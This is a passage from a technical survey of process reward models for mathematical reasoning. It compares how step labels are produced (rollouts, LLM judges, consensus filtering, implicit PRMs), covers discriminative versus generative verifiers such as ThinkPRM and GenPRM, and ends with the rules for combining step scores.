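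*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared rollout labels with the human labels in ProcessBench, using four completers with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and eight rollouts per step. Labels that put the first mistake too early were mostly on problems that the completer rarely solved. Labels from a strong Qwen completer tended to put the first mistake too late on problems that it solved easily, as one would expect from a model that repairs mistakes. Most misplaced labels on those easier problems were only a few steps off.

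### Finding the first mistake with fewer rollouts

If training uses only the steps up to the first mistake, there is no need to test every step. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, find the mistake by binary search in a method they call OmegaPRM. In the seven-step algebra example, the search could go as follows:

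1. Sample completions after step 4. At least one is right, so the first mistake comes later.
2. Sample completions after step 6. None is right, so the mistake is in step 5 or 6.
3. Sample completions after step 5. None is right, so step 5 is the first mistake.

With eight rollouts per test, the search takes 24 completions instead of 56. In general, a solution with M steps and k rollouts per test needs about k log₂ M completions instead of kM. But the search relies on every test being right. If the completer has a 10% chance of reaching the correct answer from step 4, there is a 43% chance that all eight rollouts fail. The search then moves to the first half of the solution and never tests step 5.

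OmegaPRM also saves its rollouts in a tree. A failed rollout is itself a wrong solution that begins with a known prefix, so the algorithm can search it for its own first mistake. It gives priority to short rollouts that failed from promising prefixes:

priority = 0.5^(1 − success rate of the prefix) × 0.9^(rollout length in tokens / 500)

A failed 500-token rollout has a priority of about 0.76 if 75% of the rollouts from its prefix succeeded, and 0.49 if 12.5% did. The search favours failures from prefixes that often succeed, on the idea that a PRM learns most from mistakes the generator could have avoided. A further term favours prefixes that the search has rarely visited.

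With the same amount of computation, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels, 75 times as many as the 200,000 produced by labelling every step. Binary search explains only part of the difference. Luo and colleagues divide solutions into about 16 pieces, so binary search needs four tests instead of 16, and much of the gain presumably comes from reusing rollouts. They kept a random 1.5 million labels for training. They also removed questions that were too hard or too easy for the completer, where rollout labels are least reliable.

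The OmegaPRM paper compared PRMs by using their scores to weight a majority vote among 64 solutions from Gemini Pro. On MATH-500, the PRM trained on OmegaPRM's labels reached 69.4%, against 67.6% for the one trained on PRM800K and 67.2% for ordinary majority voting. A two-point difference on 500 problems is small, but OmegaPRM also came first on GSM8K and when a second model generated the solutions.

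*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) starts the search at a point that depends on the question's difficulty. It also compares each estimated success rate with a fraction of the completers' estimated success rate from the question alone, so a low rate after the first few steps of a hard question does not necessarily count as a mistake.

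### Soft labels, hard labels and noise

The evidence on soft and hard labels conflicts. Luo and colleagues found that a PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly on a small test set, against 63.3% with hard labels. Wang and colleagues saw no substantial difference. Zhang and colleagues also saw little difference on 3 million unfiltered samples, but after filtering out about half of the data, they found that hard labels did much better. They argue that a step is either correct or not, so a soft label of 0.3 on a correct step only makes it harder to distinguish from an incorrect one. This argument applies only if the PRM is supposed to predict correctness, since 0.3 may be the right label for a PRM that predicts the probability of success.

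Ding and colleagues use their findings about noise to decide which rollout labels to trust. Their method, SCAN, begins by measuring how often the completer solves each question from scratch, which they call its self-confidence. It then makes three changes to the usual procedure:

- It keeps solutions only from questions with high self-confidence. Among these, it accepts right-answer solutions as flawless without further rollouts, and samples rollouts only for wrong-answer solutions.
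- It gives soft labels to the two steps before the first step from which every rollout fails, because the real mistake is often slightly earlier.
- It divides these soft labels by the completer's self-confidence, with a maximum of 1. If the completer solves a question 80% of the time and succeeds from a given step 40% of the time, that step gets a label of 0.5.

Ding and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter completer to build a set of 101,000 samples in about 174 GPU-hours. They estimate that this took 6% of the inference compute the ordinary method uses. A 7B PRM trained on this set scored 56.8 on ProcessBench, about the same as the 56.5 they list for PRM800K. Adding samples from two larger completers raised the score to 59.1.

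The two PRMs make very different kinds of errors, which the averages don't show. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on the larger SCAN set approved only 47.8% of flawless solutions, against 87.3% for the one trained on PRM800K. The SCAN-trained PRM located more of the mistakes (44.2% against 35.7%), but its F1 was lower. Its overall advantage came from GSM8K and MATH. SCAN selects questions that the completer can usually solve, so it's not surprising that its labels help less on hard ones.

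### A language model as judge

A language model can also label each step of a solution for correctness, as human annotators do. This requires neither rollouts nor a reference answer.

Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as their judge. It typically erred by accepting flawed steps. On ProcessBench, it approved 91% to 97% of flawless solutions, depending on the problem set, but located the first mistake in only 62.8% of flawed GSM8K solutions and 36.6% of flawed Omni-MATH ones. A PRM trained on its verdicts erred the same way, approving 95.4% of flawless Omni-MATH solutions but locating the first mistake in only 22.3% of flawed ones. A PRM trained on rollout labels for the same training solutions approved 54.4% of the flawless Omni-MATH solutions and located the first mistake in 12.1% of the flawed ones.

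Zhang and colleagues report that o1-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, has an F1 of 87.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 61.2 for the 72B judge. Labels from a judge should therefore improve as language models do. But even with a better completer, rollout labels still treat a step's probability of leading to the right answer as a measure of its correctness.

For some tasks, a program can replace the judge. The survey by Zheng and colleagues describes FoVer, which takes step labels from formal verification tools such as Z3 and Isabelle. These labels are accurate, but getting them requires translating the reasoning into a formal language. For programming tasks, CodePRM takes its labels from automated search and the results of running code.

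### Keeping only the labels that agree

Rollouts and judges tend to fail on different solutions. Zhang and colleagues therefore use consensus filtering, which keeps a solution only if the judge and the rollouts agree on where the first mistake is. They first tested it on 860,000 solutions and kept about 40%. A PRM trained on this smaller set did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

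The filter can remove a flawless solution to a hard problem. The rollouts may well fail after a correct step, while the lenient judge will probably approve the whole solution, so the labels disagree. The filter also can't catch an error that both sources make. If a mistake is easy for the completer to repair and hard for the judge to detect, both labels may be positive, and the solution stays in the training set. The filter probably also removes a larger share of hard problems than of easy ones, since both sources make more errors on hard ones.

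For the PRMs they released, Zhang and colleagues labelled 3 million samples with eight rollouts per step and kept about 1.5 million after filtering. The 7B version scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and the 72B version 78.3. The judge that helped label their training data scored only 61.2, though it had ten times as many parameters as the 7B PRM. Given that gap, requiring the judge to agree with the rollouts must have removed many of its errors.

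### Step scores from final answers alone

Changing the training objective does not by itself remove the need for good step labels. PQM trains a PRM to rank steps instead of classifying them, but *FreePRM* (2025) points out that it still relies heavily on step labels. A method that avoids these labels has to infer from the final answer which steps helped or hurt.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, do this by changing how an ORM calculates its score. They use two language models: one in training, written π, and a frozen reference model, π_ref, which is usually the same model before training. Each assigns a probability to any text, and the score compares the two:

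score of a solution = β log [π(solution) / π_ref(solution)]

β is a constant that sets the scale. Training raises this score for solutions with right answers and lowers it for the others. The probability of a solution is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so its log is a sum, and each step has a score of its own:

score of a step = β log [π(step | prefix) / π_ref(step | prefix)]

Suppose the reference model gives a step a probability of 0.08 and the trained model gives it 0.02. With β = 0.05, the value Yuan and colleagues used, the step scores 0.05 × log(0.25), or −0.07. A step whose probability rises from 0.20 in the reference model to 0.30 in the trained model scores +0.02. Yuan and colleagues call a model used this way an implicit PRM, because nobody trained it to score steps.

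They also prove a result about the sum of the step scores up to a given point:

sum of step scores so far = β log (average of e^(final score / β))

The average is over completions that the reference model, π_ref, would write from that prefix. Averaging π/π_ref over these completions cancels π_ref and leaves the total probability of all completions under π, which is 1, so only the ratio for the prefix remains. The running sum therefore behaves like a success probability, and each step score behaves like a measure of progress. For given final scores, the sum lies between the average final score and the highest possible one, which correspond to soft and hard rollout labels respectively.

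However, the result is weaker than it may seem, because it holds for any pair of language models, trained or untrained. It shows only that the step scores are consistent with the model's own scores for whole solutions, and those scores may be wrong.

The main advantage of implicit PRMs is that they take less computation to train. Yuan and colleagues calculate that their version of Math-Shepherd took 38.8 times as much computation for data collection and training as an implicit PRM. In best-of-N tests on MATH-500 with three generators, Math-Shepherd averaged 47.8%, while the implicit PRMs averaged between 45.7% and 50.4%, depending on the training objective. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the best version did not improve it. Scoring takes more computation with an implicit PRM, because both the PRM and its reference model have to process each solution, although in some tests the researchers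 dropped the reference model without losing accuracy.

Implicit PRMs are much worse at locating mistakes. Two public ones, called EurusPRM, scored about 31 in Zhang and colleagues' ProcessBench comparison. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* suggests this is because the solution's score is a plain sum of its step scores, so a wrong final answer lowers the scores of all the steps, including the correct ones before the mistake.

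That paper, from June 2026, proposes learnable credit assignment, which starts from the principle that a chain of reasoning is as strong as its weakest link. The model gives each prefix a probability pₜ of containing a mistake. During training, a formula pools these into one probability that the whole solution is wrong, which training compares with the final answer:

pooled probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_T p_T, with each weight wₜ proportional to e^(pₜ/α)

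The temperature α determines how much weight the most suspect prefixes get. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.05 to each of the first four prefixes of the algebra example and 0.90 to each of the last three. A plain average would be 0.41. With α = 1 the pooled probability is 0.59, and with α = 0.2 it is 0.88, close to the maximum of 0.90. At α = 0.2, each of the four correct prefixes has less than 1% of the weight, so the wrong answer hardly changes their scores.

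Taking the maximum fails in practice because the last prefix is the whole solution, so a model can fit every label by judging only that prefix. Training with the maximum turned the PRM into an ORM that gave all the earlier prefixes the same trivial score. The softer weights give every prefix some influence.

The paper proves that the prefix labels that minimise the expected loss are the true ones if α is small enough. The proof also requires correct prefixes to appear often enough in correct solutions, where training pushes every pₜ towards zero. The generator produces few correct solutions to problems it almost never solves. The proof also assumes that a solution is wrong exactly when it contains a mistake, which is false when flawed reasoning leads to a right answer.

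The researchers used α = 1, which scored best of 20 values on the MATH part of ProcessBench. Larger values raised scores on the Olympiad problems but lowered them on GSM8K. The researchers also trained the same 7B model on the Math-Shepherd solutions with each of several methods. Learnable credit assignment averaged 40.2 on ProcessBench, against 38.1 for PQM, 32.5 for an implicit PRM, 30.8 for OmegaPRM and 29.1 for SCAN. The average includes the MATH problems used to choose α, and PQM scored higher than learnable credit assignment on both Olympiad sets.

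Another of their experiments suggests that the pooling method is not the main limit. They trained a 4B model on PRM800K, labelling each solution only by whether it contained a step that annotators had marked wrong. With α = 0.2, the model located mistakes almost as well as one trained on all the step labels. Here the solution labels came from human judgements of the reasoning, so no flawed solution was labelled correct. One accurate label per solution apparently provides much of the information needed to locate mistakes.

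### Comparing the sources on one base model

All the PRMs in the table started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a 7B mathematics model. The last three columns give F1 scores on ProcessBench.

| Step labels | Training samples | Trained by | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Math-Shepherd rollouts | 440,000 | Zhang and colleagues | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| None (implicit PRM) | Math-Shepherd solutions | *The Weakest Link Tells It All* | 45.2 | 25.1 | 32.5 |
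| Qwen rollouts | 860,000 | Zhang and colleagues | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| None (learnable credit assignment) | Math-Shepherd solutions | *The Weakest Link Tells It All* | 65.7 | 19.9 | 40.2 |
| 72B judge | 860,000 | Zhang and colleagues | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | Zhang and colleagues | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| SCAN rollouts, larger set | 197,000 | Ding and colleagues | 80.9 | 44.2 | 59.1 |
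| Rollouts and judge in agreement | 1,500,000 | Zhang and colleagues | 82.4 | 66.3 | 73.5 |

The sources of step labels differ most on hard problems. As in Wu and colleagues' experiment, PRMs trained on Math-Shepherd labels do nearly as well on GSM8K as those trained on human labels, but they fail on Omni-MATH. PRM800K covers only MATH problems, yet the PRM trained on it did far better on Olympiad problems than those trained on the larger rollout sets.

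The rows also differ in which models wrote the solutions and which problems they worked on. Math-Shepherd's solutions come from small 2023 models working on GSM8K and MATH, PRM800K's from a version of GPT-4, and Qwen's from its own models working on about 500,000 problems. These differences alone can change which labels look best. Math-Shepherd found that its automatic labels beat PRM800K at selecting solutions written by a Llama 2 model, and attributed this to having four times as much data and to the difference between GPT-4's solutions and Llama's. The sample counts are not comparable either, since PRM800K has far fewer than 264,000 solutions.

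The fairest comparison in the table is between Qwen's rollouts and its judge, which labelled the same 860,000 solutions, and the judge's labels gave a score 6.4 points higher. Consensus filtering on those solutions only matched the judge, so much of the jump to 73.5 must come from the larger dataset behind the released model. A human-labelled set of the same size and variety might do even better, but none of these studies had one.

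SCAN's position in the table also depends on its data. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, SCAN scored 29.1 with Math-Shepherd solutions, about half of what Ding and colleagues report with their own solutions. Its success may therefore come more from the choice of questions and solutions than from how it adjusts the labels.

ProcessBench also favours labels that measure correctness, because it tests whether a model can find the first wrong step. The ranking changed when Zhang and colleagues used the PRMs for best-of-8. Accuracy averaged over seven test sets was 65.9% with Qwen's rollout labels, 65.3% with the judge's and 64.9% with human ones. They attribute this to the test, which gives full credit for right answers reached by flawed reasoning, but someone who only needs right answers could reasonably prefer the rollout labels.

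## Verifiers that output a score and verifiers that write out their check

A PRM is usually a language model with some further training, and it can score steps in two ways. A discriminative PRM reads a solution and outputs a number for each step. A generative PRM first writes out a check of the steps, and the score comes from the verdict at the end. Generative PRMs need far fewer step labels, but their checks are often longer than the solutions. General reasoning models can also write such checks without special training, and the best of these models find mistakes more reliably than any PRM covered here.

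### Reading a score from the model

At every token, a language model computes a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. Its last layer normally turns this list into probabilities for the next token. Many discriminative PRMs have a classification head instead, which turns the list at the end of each step into one number between 0 and 1:

sₜ = σ(w · hₜ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

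Here hₜ is the list at the end of step t, and training sets the weights w and b along with the rest of the model. Other PRMs keep the original layer and learn to predict one of two tokens after each step, such as "+" or "−". If the probability is computed over only those two tokens, the probability of "+" follows the same formula, with the raw output for "+" minus the raw output for "−" in place of w · hₜ + b.

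The usual training loss is binary cross-entropy. For a step with label rₜ and score sₜ it is

loss = −[rₜ log sₜ + (1 − rₜ) log(1 − sₜ)]

If the labels stop at the first mistake, minimising the sum of this loss over the labelled steps is the same as maximising the log-likelihood of the mistake's labelled position. The formula also works with soft labels. For a step labelled 0.375, the loss is lowest when the score is 0.375.

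A discriminative PRM takes little compute to run. Its output at each token depends only on the text up to that point, so one forward pass over a finished solution gives each step the score it would have received if the solution had stopped there.

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, train a PRM of this kind on an unusual target. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that assigns each token to a few of them. The router gives every expert a probability, and the researchers found that the chosen experts tend to get more of the total in steps that existing PRMs rate highly. They combine three statistics into a confidence score:

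confidence of a step = M + H − D

M is the average probability assigned to the chosen experts over the whole step, H is the same average over the step's opening tokens, and D measures how much the probability varies within the step. Deng and colleagues rescale each statistic to between 0 and 1 within a solution. A 7B PRM then learns to predict the confidence score using squared-error loss. Creating the labels requires no rollouts, judge or known answers.

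In tests of the PRM, it picked the lowest-scoring step in a solution, and the generator rewrote everything from there. The tests used five generators on six benchmarks, which covered code, general knowledge, instruction following and logic as well as mathematics. Average accuracy was 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points higher than with the best competing PRM. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 64.3%, compared with 62.9% with that competitor and 61.0% without rewriting.

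Because the labels are rescaled, the least confident step gets a low score even in a flawless solution, so a low score does not necessarily indicate a mistake. The signal is also fairly weak. When Deng and colleagues used routing confidence directly on solutions with wrong answers, it picked the best step to restart from 58% of the time, compared with 51% for a random choice.

### Writing out a check

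A discriminative PRM has to judge a step with a fixed amount of computation. A generative PRM can work through the step first. For step 5 of the algebra example, it might write that 2(3x − 7) is 6x − 14, that the solution has 6x − 7, and that the step is therefore incorrect. Training uses the ordinary language-model loss on example checks:

loss = −(sum of log P(token | problem, solution, check so far) over the tokens of the check)

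To turn a finished check into a score, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, append the question of whether the solution is correct and compare the probabilities of the two possible answers:

score = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

If "yes" has a probability of 0.06 and "no" 0.54, the score is 0.10. The division removes the probability that went to other words.

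After a page of reasoning, the model usually assigns nearly all the probability to one verdict word, so scores cluster near 0 and 1. This makes it hard to rank solutions that all pass. Sampling several checks and averaging their scores helps. If three checks give 0.98 and a fourth finds a problem and gives 0.02, the average is 0.74. Rerunning a discriminative PRM doesn't help because it gives the same score every time.

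### ThinkPRM: about 1% of the labels

Khalifa and colleagues first prompted reasoning models to judge solutions without further training. Changing a few words of the prompt could move the F1 score by 3 or 4 points. Some checks ended with no usable verdict because the model started solving the problem itself, repeated itself or reached the length limit. Most accurate checks were under 3,000 tokens long, while many inaccurate ones were 7,000 or 8,000 tokens long.

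Their model, ThinkPRM, learns from examples of good checks. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, wrote several checks for each of many PRM800K solutions. The researchers kept a check only if it had a readable verdict for every step, all the verdicts matched the human labels, and it was no longer than 4,096 tokens. They stopped at 1,000 checks, split roughly evenly between solutions with right and wrong final answers. These checks contain about 8,000 step verdicts, about 1% as many as the 712,000 labels the researchers used to train a discriminative PRM for comparison. Training a 14B model on the 1,000 checks took 1.5 hours on one GPU.

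The filter needs labels for every step. When the researchers instead kept checks whose final verdict agreed with whether the solution's final answer was correct, they got twice as many training examples, but the resulting PRM was clearly worse. A check can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, and requiring it to match the label on every step makes this less likely.

The table shows F1 scores on the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench. The models only had to classify each solution as correct or incorrect, which is easier than the usual task of locating the first mistake, so these scores are not comparable with the usual ProcessBench scores. Random guessing scores 32.7.

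| Base model | F1 when prompted | No usable verdict | F1 after training | No usable verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.4 | 55.1% | 75.7 | 2.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45.7 | 20.9% | 74.0 | 1.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 67.8 | 18.6% | 85.7 | 2.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 55.5 | 10.9% | 73.2 | 7.9% |

Much of the smallest model's improvement must come from learning to finish a check and state a verdict. Asking the untrained 14B model to find the first wrong step before giving its verdict also raised its score from 67.8 to 76.6, about half the gain from training.

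ThinkPRM also beat the discriminative PRM built on the same base model, by up to 8 points on ProcessBench. In best-of-N selection on MATH problems, its accuracy was equal or higher at every sample size. In beam search, the 1.5B ThinkPRM led by about 5 points. It was trained only on mathematics but led by 8 points on graduate-level physics questions and by 4.5 on programming problems.

These tests are small, with 100 MATH problems, 86 physics questions and 200 programming problems. The discriminative PRM may also have been at a disadvantage, because Khalifa and colleagues used its score for the last step as its score for the whole solution, and training on PRM800K does not teach a PRM to score the steps after a mistake. Both PRMs also scored the same number of solutions, but ThinkPRM used far more computation on each.

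A weakness specific to written checks is that once ThinkPRM has marked a step incorrect, it becomes more likely to reject the steps that follow. Training ThinkPRM on 65,000 checks instead of 1,000 raised its accuracy on MATH but lowered it somewhat outside mathematics.

### GenPRM: checking with code

In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) let the verifier run code. For each step, it writes an analysis and then a short Python program to test the step. It reads the program's output before giving a verdict of "Yes" or "No". The step's score is the probability of "Yes", averaged if the step is checked more than once.

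The training set has 23,000 examples, all from MATH problems. Their labels come from rollouts. To allow for difficult problems, a step counts as correct if the success rate after it is at least 80% of the rate before it. This rule gave an F1 of 75.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 73.2 for ordinary hard labels. QwQ-32B, the successor to the preview model, wrote the analyses and programs. The researchers then discarded about half of the candidate solutions because a language-model judge disagreed with the rollout labels.

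A 7B model trained on the same data as GenPRM-7B, but to answer "Yes" or "No" with no written check, scored 60.0 on ProcessBench. GenPRM-7B scored 75.2 with one check per step and 80.5 with eight. Most of this gain comes from the written analysis. With eight checks, the fully trained model scored 79.3 if it stopped after the analysis, 79.9 if it also wrote a program but didn't run it, and 80.5 if the program ran. Running the programs helped more when there was no analysis. A version trained only to write programs scored 64.2 without running them and 69.6 with their output. The analysis probably catches most of the arithmetic errors that a short program would find, and a program helps less with a misread condition or an unjustified claim.

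GenPRM has a smaller lead over good discriminative PRMs. The Qwen team's 7B PRM, trained on labels that rollouts and a judge agreed on, scores 73.5. GenPRM with a single check scores only 1.7 points higher, but it was trained on far fewer solutions.

### GPRM: reading the rest of the solution

Ordinary PRMs judge a step from the text up to that point. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) also gives the model the later steps and its own verdicts on the earlier ones. The later steps can help because reasoning models often explore an idea and then correct themselves, so what looks like a mistake may be resolved later in the solution.

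For each step, GPRM writes an analysis under four headings: whether the step agrees with earlier ones, whether later steps use it sensibly, whether it is still relevant to the problem, and whether it is valid on its own. It then gives a verdict, which becomes part of the input for the next step. GPRM was trained first on 80,000 solutions into which a 235B model had inserted errors, then with reinforcement learning on about 20,000 hard examples from PRM800K.

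The researchers removed parts of the input from the 4B model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

| Input | PRMBench | ProcessBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full input | 72.9 | 72.3 |
| No earlier verdicts | 69.8 | 61.1 |
| No later steps | 71.6 | 56.3 |
| Neither | 66.2 | 57.0 |

On ProcessBench, the earlier verdicts help only when the model also sees the later steps. Without the later steps, it scores about the same with the earlier verdicts (56.3) as without them (57.0). The later steps matter much less on PRMBench, where the errors were inserted into correct solutions and may be easier to spot locally.

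After reinforcement learning, the 4B model scored 74.3 on ProcessBench and a 14B version scored 75.8. These scores are close to that of GenPRM-7B with one check, so the extra context did not improve the overall result much. GPRM did better on PRMBench, where its 4B model scored 73.9 and GenPRM-7B scored 67.4. But both PRMBench and GPRM's main training set consist of errors that a language model inserted.

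Some evidence for GPRM also comes from outside mathematics. On a benchmark of failed runs by language-model agents, the 14B version found the earliest critical mistake 54.0% of the time, compared with 45.0% for the best GPT-4.1-based method tested.

GPRM is awkward for search because it judges a step using later steps, which don't exist yet for a new prefix. The generator has to complete every candidate before GPRM can judge its next step. In a search with eight candidates per step, this raised token use by 72%, from about 152,000 to 262,000 tokens per problem, and average accuracy from 48.6% to 55.0%. When the solutions are already finished, as in best-of-N, using the later steps increases token use by only 16%.

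### Prompted judges against trained PRMs

QwQ-32B generated the checks used to train GenPRM, and it finds mistakes better than the models trained on them. *Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that QwQ-32B scored 83.7 when prompted to judge ProcessBench solutions, and that the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.5. Both learned to reason through reinforcement learning on final answers, without step labels. OpenAI's o1-mini scores higher, at 87.9.

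The size of the model matters a great deal here. GenPRM's base models come from a family called R1-Distill, which DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. Feng and colleagues tested the same models as prompted judges:

| Base model | Prompted as a judge | Trained as GenPRM, one check | Trained as GenPRM, eight checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 53.0 | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 76.7 | 77.6 | 82.6 |

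Training added 22 points to the 7B model and less than 1 point to the 32B model. The two papers may have used different prompts and settings, but a difference this large suggests that PRM training mostly gives small models an ability that large reasoning models already have. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* also compares a trained PRM with its base model under the same prompt and reports that training helps most when the reasoning is complex and the base model's judgements are unreliable.

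The broadest recent comparison, *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, October 2025), tested 29 verifiers on 200 solutions to recent Olympiad-level problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and mathematicians graded all 1,860 steps. They failed a step if it relied on an earlier mistake or did not sufficiently justify a claim. The scores below measure how well each verifier found the first mistake, using the same F1 formula as ProcessBench.

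| Verifier | Type | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | Prompted judge | – | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Prompted judge | – | 60.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompted judge | 83.5 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Trained PRM | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Trained PRM | 73.5 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Prompted judge | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Prompted judge | 32.6 | 16.0 |

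The best judge scores nearly twice as high as the best PRM. Pandit and colleagues found that weak verifiers fail by marking almost every step as correct. But the PRMs are built on an older generation of base models, and they still beat the prompted general models of that generation. They were also trained to a looser standard, under which a true but poorly justified step could pass. The table is therefore better evidence of how fast general models have improved than of what PRM training would do for a current one. The test included no trained generative PRMs such as ThinkPRM or GenPRM. All of its judges are now at least a year old, so today's best judges probably have a larger lead.

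Judges are less reliable on problems they cannot solve. In Feng and colleagues' data, DeepSeek-R1 judged 82% of ProcessBench solutions correctly when it could solve the problem and 69% when it could not. For Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary chat model, the figures were 73% and 31%. Part of the gap must exist because solutions to hard problems are also hard to check.

When the same study used judges to choose among solutions from the strong generators QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, the Qwen team's 72B PRM often did worse than majority voting. Letting each generator rank its own solutions worked better, especially with many samples. Yet on difficult problems, fewer than 10% of the solutions the generators accepted were right. Even a fairly accurate judge can do this poorly when right solutions are rare. If 1% of the samples are right, a judge that accepts 90% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones will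 be right about only 8% of those it accepts. A verifier for very hard problems therefore needs to accept wrong solutions extremely rarely.

Verifiers that write out their check can still accept right answers reached by bad reasoning. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) tested four models: two discriminative PRMs, GenPRM-7B and a judgement model. They graded 79% to 90% of fully sound solutions correctly, but only 42% to 68% of those that reached a right answer by flawed reasoning. They caught most circular arguments and did worst when part of the reasoning was missing, with an accuracy of 18% to 49%.

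### What a check costs

Suppose a generator writes 64 solutions of 500 tokens each, and a written check takes 3,000 tokens, the midpoint of ThinkPRM's usual range of 1,000 to 5,000.

| Verifier | Tokens in solutions | Tokens in checks | Total written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discriminative PRM | 32,000 | 0 | 32,000 |
| Generative, one check each | 32,000 | 192,000 | 224,000 |
| Generative, eight checks each | 32,000 | 1,536,000 | 1,568,000 |

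The discriminative PRM still has to read the 32,000 tokens, but it can process a whole solution at once, while a generative one must write its check token by token. If the generator and the verifier are the same size, checking each of 64 solutions once takes as much computation as generating 384 more. A fair test would therefore compare best-of-64 using written checks with majority voting over 448 samples. Zhao and colleagues made this kind of comparison on a set of competition problems. Majority voting over more samples was more accurate with a small token budget, but using the extra tokens for GenPRM's checks was better with a large one.

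The verifier's size also matters, since computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. If their checks are equally long, eight checks by GenPRM-7B take about 1.75 times as much computation as one by QwQ-32B and score lower (80.5 against 83.7). A single check by GenPRM-7B takes less than a quarter of the computation of one by QwQ-32B and scores 75.2. The small trained model makes more sense as a verifier when computation is limited than as a way to match the large one through repeated checks.

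Discriminative PRMs have the clearest advantage in a search that scores thousands of prefixes. A strong judge suits tasks with fewer solutions or higher stakes, such as grading a proof. It can also label a training set once, and a small PRM trained on that set can then reproduce its labels, including the errors, using little compute.

Judges may be better suited to agent tasks, because PRMs trained for these tasks are less common and a single action, such as running a program, can already use a lot of resources. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses general models to choose among several proposed actions at each step. As the number of proposals rose from one to nine, the success rate rose from 48.7% to 55.7% on TauBench, which tests customer-service agents, and from 49.8% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line.

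## Choosing among finished solutions

Once all N solutions are complete, a verifier only has to rank them. Ranking with a PRM requires a rule for combining its step scores. In the best-known experiment, on competition mathematics, a PRM chose solutions much better than an ORM did. Later tests on other subjects have mostly found no such advantage.

### From step scores to a solution score

Four rules are common for combining step scores into one score for the whole solution. The product rule multiplies the step scores, the minimum rule takes the lowest, the mean rule averages them, and the last-step rule uses only the final one. The table applies these rules to three solutions with invented scores.

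| Solution | Product | Minimum | Mean | Last step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three steps at 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Eight steps at 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Ten steps, one in the middle at 0.30 and the rest at 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The product picks the three-step solution, the minimum and the mean pick the eight-step one, and the last-step rule picks the ten-step one. The mean also ranks the ten-step solution above the three-step one, although the PRM scores one of its ten steps as probably wrong. Averaging makes little sense for correctness scores because a single mistake can ruin a solution no matter how many other steps are correct.

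If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all the earlier ones are, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole solution is correct. In that case, the three-step solution is the safer choice because the eight-step one has more places to go wrong. But this only works if the scores are accurate. If a PRM never gives a sound step more than 0.98, a flawless solution with 5 steps can score at most 0.90, and one with 50 steps at most 0.36. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that their product rule is slightly biased against solutions with more steps. Using the minimum score avoids this penalty but ignores every score except the lowest, so a solution with one step at 0.5 ties with a solution that has five steps at 0.5.

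Multiplying makes less sense for success probabilities, because each one already accounts for the rest of the solution. Suppose one solution takes an unusual route and its success probability goes from 0.30 to 0.60 to 0.95, while another stays at 0.60 for all three steps. The second has the higher product (0.22 against 0.17), although the first is much more likely to be right. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using the last score for PRMs trained on rollouts. They note that this departs from the original purpose of a PRM, since an ORM already provides a single score at the end.

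Their own results support this advice only in part. The table shows average best-of-8 accuracy on seven test sets, with a 7B Qwen generator.

| PRM | Step labels | Last step | Product | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd data | Rollouts | 65.4% | 64.3% | 64.9% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Rollouts | 64.1% | 64.2% | 64.5% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Rollouts | 63.1% | 64.9% | 63.5% |
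| Qwen model trained on PRM800K | Human | 64.7% | 64.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Rollouts and judge in agreement | 66.1% | 67.6% | 67.1% |

The last-step rule was best for only one of the three PRMs trained on rollouts. Even that PRM did about equally well under all three rules when a 72B model wrote the solutions.

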